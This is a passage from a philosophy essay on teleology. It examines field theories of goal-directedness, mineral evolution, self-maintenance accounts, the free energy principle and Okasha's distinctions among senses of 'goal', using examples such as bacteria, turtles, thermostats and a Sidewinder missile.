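In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) count any physical structure that encloses smaller things as a field. Suppose a scrap of food is dissolving in water. The concentration of dissolved chemicals is highest beside the food and falls with distance, and this gradient is the field. A bacterium that starts anywhere in the gradient swims, on average, towards higher concentrations. Drag from the water and imperfect steering keep taking it off course, but it can recover because, wherever it drifts, it is still inside the gradient, which rises towards the food. The gradient therefore makes the bacterium's behaviour both plastic and persistent.

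The sound of a ship guides a torpedo toward it. The torpedo's motors and circuits make it turn, but they contain no information about where the ship is. Babcock and McShea therefore distinguish mechanism, which is inside the torpedo, from guidance, which comes from the sound around it. Similarly, young sunflowers turn to follow the sun, but they stop turning in a greenhouse with a fixed lamp, even though their internal machinery is intact.

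McShea and Babcock (2024) compare two watches in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*. An old mechanical watch that runs slow stays slow until someone resets it, so it is not goal-directed. A watch that gets the time from a phone's radio signal corrects itself wherever its owner goes, because the signal is all around it.

Aristotle thought that artefacts get their ends from outside, from craftsmen, while living things have theirs within. In field theory, everything gets its direction from outside, and a craftsman's intention is only one of many sources.

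Babcock and McShea call plasticity and persistence "hallmarks" of goal-directed systems but do not offer a definition, and they do not insist that all and only such systems move within fields. This protects their view from the counterexamples that troubled Nagel. But it also means they describe how goal-directed systems tend to work without yet explaining what makes one outcome the goal.

### Does the field determine the goal?

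According to Babcock and McShea, guidance must come from a source with information about the goal. The food gradient meets this condition, since following it leads to food, but some of their other examples do not. A dung beetle rolls its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line, before other beetles can steal it. It keeps to the line by using the Milky Way, which carries no information about dung piles.

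They also imagine an organism that moves towards light early in life and away from it later, after a gene switches. The same light guides it both times, so the light alone can't determine its goal. They reply that there are two systems. Light guides the organism, and a chemical field inside the organism probably controls the gene. That may well explain how the reversal happens, but it implies that the goal depends on the organism's internal state as well as on the light. A thermostat raises the same problem. The air around it may be at 16°C, but nothing in the air sets the target at 20°C.

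The Sidewinder missile is an even harder case. The heat field around the aircraft's engine guides it at first, and then the heat field around the flare does. Neither field makes the aircraft the target and the flare a distraction.

Field theory has one advantage when the goal no longer exists. Okasha argues that feedback alone cannot explain the goal of a salmon whose native stream has dried up. A field, however, need not come from the goal. Some sea turtles use the Earth's magnetic field to return to the beach where they hatched. If builders removed the beach, the magnetic field would still guide a turtle to the same place. But turtles from different beaches swim through the same magnetic field, so the difference between their goals must lie in the turtles or their pasts.

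A system can seem goal-directed even when there is no field to guide it. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, accepts that a bacterium without a gradient would show nothing like goal-directed behaviour. But a torpedo circling in an empty, silent sea seems to be searching for a ship. A field theorist could say that the torpedo would follow the sound of a ship if there were one, but that brings back the difficulties with counterfactuals.

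### Wants as fields

A woman is walking to the post office to send a letter. A neighbour stops her for a chat, then a dog chases her off the pavement, but each time she returns to her route. McShea and Babcock suggest that her desire to send the letter brings her back much as the gradient brings back the bacterium. They hypothesize that a desire or intention is a large, lasting pattern in the brain, perhaps of neural activity, that physically surrounds the smaller, faster processes of thought and muscle control.

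Babcock and McShea take from David Hume the idea that thinking alone never moves anyone to act. A man can work out which bakery is nearest and where he left his car keys, but he will not go unless he wants bread. His thoughts supply the mechanism and his desire the guidance. The desire comes from still larger fields, such as the smell from a bakery or an advertisement in the morning paper. Even an inborn fear of spiders, which they attribute to some six-month-old babies, comes from the environment in which the species evolved.

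If they are right, an intention is one case of goal-directedness and not its source, as Bennett also held. This supports the circularity objection.

McShea and Babcock admit that the proposal is speculative. They say that nothing known about the brain contradicts it, but that positive evidence is lacking. They also use "wanting", "preferring" and "intending" more or less interchangeably, which fits poorly with their own example. A man does not want to clear the pine cones from his yard, but he thinks he should, and ends up with a resigned intention to do it. His intention settles a conflict among his wants, so it seems to be more than another want.

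Field theory also has difficulty explaining what a desire is about. The bacterium's gradient leads to food because the food produces it. No letter box produces the pattern in the woman's brain, so something else must make it a desire to post a letter rather than to meet the neighbour who lives on the way. Field theory could explain why scientists keep returning to their search for a non-existent element, because their desire exists even though the element does not. But it would need a theory of representation to explain what makes this a desire for that element.

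McShea and Babcock are willing to say that a ball in a bowl "wants" to reach the bottom. They use the quotation marks to acknowledge an enormous difference in complexity, not to mark a metaphor. This would answer the objection that the word is only a metaphor, but only by making "wants" too weak to explain the ball's goal.

### Do minerals have goals?

Babcock argues that nothing confines goals and functions to living things, and that philosophers who try to confine them keep failing. Justin Garson, for example, explains functions by selection, including selection among things that outlast one another without reproducing. But when waves grind the rocks on a beach together, the hard ones outlast the soft ones, so on his account hardness seems to have a function. Garson replies that selection requires a population, and that the rocks interact too little to form one. Pierrick Bourrat answered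 in 2021 with Darwin's case of plants at the edge of a desert, where drought can select between two plants that never affect each other.

Babcock's main case is mineral evolution, a hypothesis that Robert Hazen and his colleagues proposed in 2008. It begins with about a dozen minerals in the dust clouds that form stars and planets. Gravity pulls the dust into clumps, which attract more dust. Heat and water then alter the minerals inside the growing clumps until there are about 250 kinds, the same ones found in meteorites. Later changes on Earth raised the number to roughly 5,000.

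Babcock treats the gravity, heat and water as fields. He argues that the early stages are plastic and persistent because clouds that start out differently and are disturbed in different ways still produce roughly the same 250 minerals, out of a far larger number of possible ones. He also argues that minerals can have functional traits, such as the change in quartz's crystal structure at 573°C. He counts this change as functional because it helps quartz persist as quartz, while other minerals break down.

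Hazen's group said they were not describing Darwinian natural selection. The geologist Minik Rosing objected that minerals pass on no information, so identical ones will form again whenever the physical and chemical conditions return. That suggests a simpler explanation of the 250 minerals, which is that similar ingredients produce similar results under similar conditions.

It also casts doubt on whether the process is persistent. If a collision stripped a young planet of its water, nothing in Babcock's account suggests that other parts of the planet would change to restore the missing minerals. The planet would end up with different ones. A hurricane is a better candidate, because it forms an eye and an eye wall that help maintain the airflow the storm depends on.

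### When a system merely settles down

Bedau objects that the behaviour of the marble in the bowl lacks value. The same objection applies to minerals, since a mineral is no better off for settling into a stable form.

Babcock replies that we deny goals to such systems because we understand them too well. If biologists discovered a law that predicted almost perfectly how microbes find food, microbes would seem more like falling rocks, but their behaviour would not have changed. Babcock concludes that they would be just as goal-directed as before, only less mysterious.

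This is a good reply to Nagel, who excluded the marble because the laws of physics alone explain its return. It is less effective against Bedau, because finding food would still be good for a microbe after the discovery, while reaching the bottom of a bowl would still not be good for a marble.

Babcock's other reply is that goal-directedness comes in degrees. He ranks a falling rock lowest, then rocks on a beach and balls in bowls, then hurricanes, and perhaps minerals above those. He measures this by how far something can stray from its course and still return. McShea and Babcock instead count how many levels of fields are nested inside one another and how many such hierarchies operate side by side. The ball has one level, while the beetle has many, for steering, growth, repair and the control of its internal chemistry. The two measures could produce different rankings, since a machine might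 have many levels of control and still recover from only the slightest disturbance. Until field theorists choose between them, it is unclear what makes one thing more goal-directed than another.

Treating any state a system settles into as its goal is also problematic. Barandiaran and Rama point out in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that such a system could never fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal. On this view, the main goal of every living thing would be to die.

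### Systems that keep themselves going

To stay alive, an organism has to keep taking in energy and using it to maintain the parts that let it take in more. Barandiaran and Rama belong to a tradition that explains goals and functions by this kind of organisation. On their view, the heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, lungs and other organs rely on its pumping, and the heart relies on them in turn. This explanation does not require a designer or refer to the history of the species. Rocks, cars and clouds do not maintain themselves in this way.

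Flames and hurricanes make the boundary harder to draw, since they too help to keep themselves going. As Babcock explains, Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich try to exclude them by requiring a network of parts that constrain and sustain one another, whereas outside conditions largely determine a flame or a storm. But they allow that if such things do contribute to their own maintenance, they may have ends of a radically different kind. Babcock thinks their theory therefore still allows ends outside life. Garson also objects that a panic disorder helps to maintain itself, so the theory seems to give it a function.

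Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea from bodies to behaviour. A habit maintains itself, because exercising it strengthens the muscles and neural connections that make it possible. Over time an animal's habits come to depend on one another, forming an organisation that the animal also has to maintain. Maintaining it is a general goal, and particular goals belong to a hierarchy beneath it. For example, a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in a certain glass must find both the drink and the glass. If the fridge is empty, she can try a shop, and if the shop has none, a café.

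On this account, behaviour is goal-directed only if the goal shapes how it starts, adjusts and ends. An agent that succeeds moves on to something else that matters to it, while one that fails varies its attempt, tries another method or gives up the goal. The thermostat with a weak boiler does none of these things, and keeps the boiler on all winter however long the room stays at 16°C. A robot may stop when it finishes a task, but Barandiaran and Rama say it is indifferent to having finished.

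Barandiaran and Rama illustrate failure with an experiment on infants aged between 8 and 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy in place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant often reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama explain the mistake by a mismatch between the infant's habit of reaching for A and its further goal of finding the toy. The standard for failure comes from the infant's own activity and doesn't depend on anyone else's intentions.

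The account can also allow for goals that no longer exist. A migrating bird may keep flying towards a breeding ground that climate change has ruined, because its established ways of navigating still lead it there. This explanation is more satisfactory than field theory's treatment of the sea turtle because it explicitly attributes part of the behaviour to the animal itself.

However, it is incomplete as a reductive analysis, because the guest's behaviour has to adjust "in relation to the goal", a phrase a reductionist would need to replace. Barandiaran and Rama describe a goal as a kind of tension that shapes behaviour, like the slope of a surface under a rolling ball, and as something that ultimately serves self-maintenance. This is a promising start, but it doesn't yet explain in goal-free terms why the infant's goal is to find the toy rather than to touch the cloth that covers it.

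If self-maintenance is necessary for having goals, the Sidewinder has none of its own. Nahas (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Organisms as Agents*. He argues that goals must originate in an agent, which he characterises as a system that pursues a way of life, and that artefacts derive their purposes from agents. Babcock and McShea model organisms on artefacts, but Nahas thinks we must understand an agent's purpose before we can understand an artefact's.

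An agent in this sense need not intend anything. A spider's web is for catching flies, and it presumably gets that purpose from the spider's way of life, even if the spider has never formed an intention. So an artefact could get its purpose from an agent without any intention being involved. This makes little practical difference for missiles, because the agents are people who build them intentionally.

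### Looking ahead

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, neither deny goals to everything that lacks a self-maintaining body nor treat all goals alike. They sort systems by how far ahead their internal models reach. Their framework is the free energy principle, on which we can describe a self-organising system as keeping a quantity F low:

F = −log P(o | m) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o, m)]

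Here, o is what the system senses, m is its model of the world, s is the hidden state of the world that caused the sensation, and Q(s) is the system's current guess about s. The first term, called surprise, is large when the sensation had a low probability under the model. The second term measures how far the guess is from the best one the model allows, and it is never below zero.

Suppose a lizard feels too hot. In its model, this sensation has a probability of ¼, so the surprise is −log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. The model also implies that a lizard that feels too hot has an 80 per cent chance of being in the sun. If the lizard guesses that sun and shade are equally likely, the second term is about 0.32 and F is about 2.32. If it revises its guess to 80 per cent sun, F falls to 2. To lower F further, the lizard must change what it senses. It crawls under a rock and feels comfortable, a sensation with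 a probability of ¾ in its model. With an accurate guess, F is now about 0.42.

The model's probabilities play the role that desires play in more familiar explanations. This is a little odd, because a lizard in a heatwave might have good reason to expect to be too hot without aiming to be. The probabilities therefore have to reflect the states characteristic of a healthy lizard, not just the states it has been in most often, and a reductionist would have to explain "healthy" without mentioning goals.

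Beni and Friston allow that even a cooling cup of tea is goal-directed in a basic sense, since it approaches the temperature of the room. But how fast it cools depends only on the present difference in temperature. A thermostat also reacts to present conditions, and evolution has no foresight either. By contrast, a woman who adds cold milk to her tea considers what would happen if she drank it now and what she might learn from a careful sip. Such an agent acts to minimise *expected* free energy, which is the expected cost of an action minus the information it should bring. Her goal is a future state in her model, and it can be her goal even if it never comes about.

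Unlike the organisational accounts, this one gives machines a way to qualify. A heating controller that compared several schedules against tomorrow's weather forecast would look further ahead than a thermostat. An old chess program also looks further ahead, examining thousands of possible continuations before each move, but few people think it wants to win. How far a system looks ahead may indicate how well it plans, but not whether it has aims of its own.

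The account also depends on the system really having a model. Beni and Friston are often more cautious, saying for example that sophisticated systems "look as if they" evaluate the consequences of their choices. If the model is only a convenient description, the metaphor objection applies again. If it is real, we need to know what makes a physical state of the system a model of tomorrow's weather, and answers that appeal to functions may themselves depend on goals.

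### One concept or several?

These theories disagree so widely about which things have goals that they may not all be about the same thing. Okasha distinguishes three contexts in which biologists attribute goals. In the first, they attribute a goal to any process that reliably reaches an endpoint, such as a tadpole's development or an insect's flight towards a light. In the second, the study of animal minds, behaviour has a goal only if it comes from something like a belief and a desire. In the third, evolutionary biologists treat an organism as if it were trying to survive and reproduce. They may say, for instance, that a female rat kills malformed pups because she does not want to waste resources on them.

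An insect that flies towards a light has a goal in the first sense but probably not in the second. Experimenters can test for the second by training a rat to press a lever for a reward and then making the reward unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, its behaviour is only a habit. Worker honeybees that eat other workers' eggs have a goal in the third sense, but Okasha thinks that they don't literally want anything.

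These senses of "goal" can conflict. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The tip might be the ant's goal in the first sense, but it is not in the third, because the climb helps the parasite reproduce, not the ant. Okasha uses this case to show that we can treat an organism as an agent only if its traits mostly work towards one end, a condition he calls unity of purpose.

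Okasha is writing about biology, but his distinctions also help with the Sidewinder. The missile is goal-directed in the first sense because it steers. It fails a test like the rat's because it would fly on even if the war ended while it was in the air. The third sense has a counterpart in engineering. The seeker, fins and warhead all contribute to destroying aircraft, so engineers can usefully talk as if the missile wanted to destroy one, and this talk reflects a real fact about how its parts fit together.

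Field theorists can answer that all these systems share one architecture, in which something large guides something small within it. McShea and Babcock call this claim an informed bet. If they are right, Okasha will have less reason to suspect that goal-directed processes have only our reaction to them in common. But they define fields so broadly that even a balloon's wall is a field for the gas inside it, so systems that share this architecture may have little else in common.

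A single analysis might nevertheless cover steering in minds, organisms and machines. It would explain why the Sidewinder turned towards the Su-22 and then, if the flare story is right, towards a flare, but not why only the second turn was a mistake. In Okasha's second sense, whether a turn was a mistake would depend on what some mind was trying to do, and in the engineers' version of the third sense, on what the missile is for.
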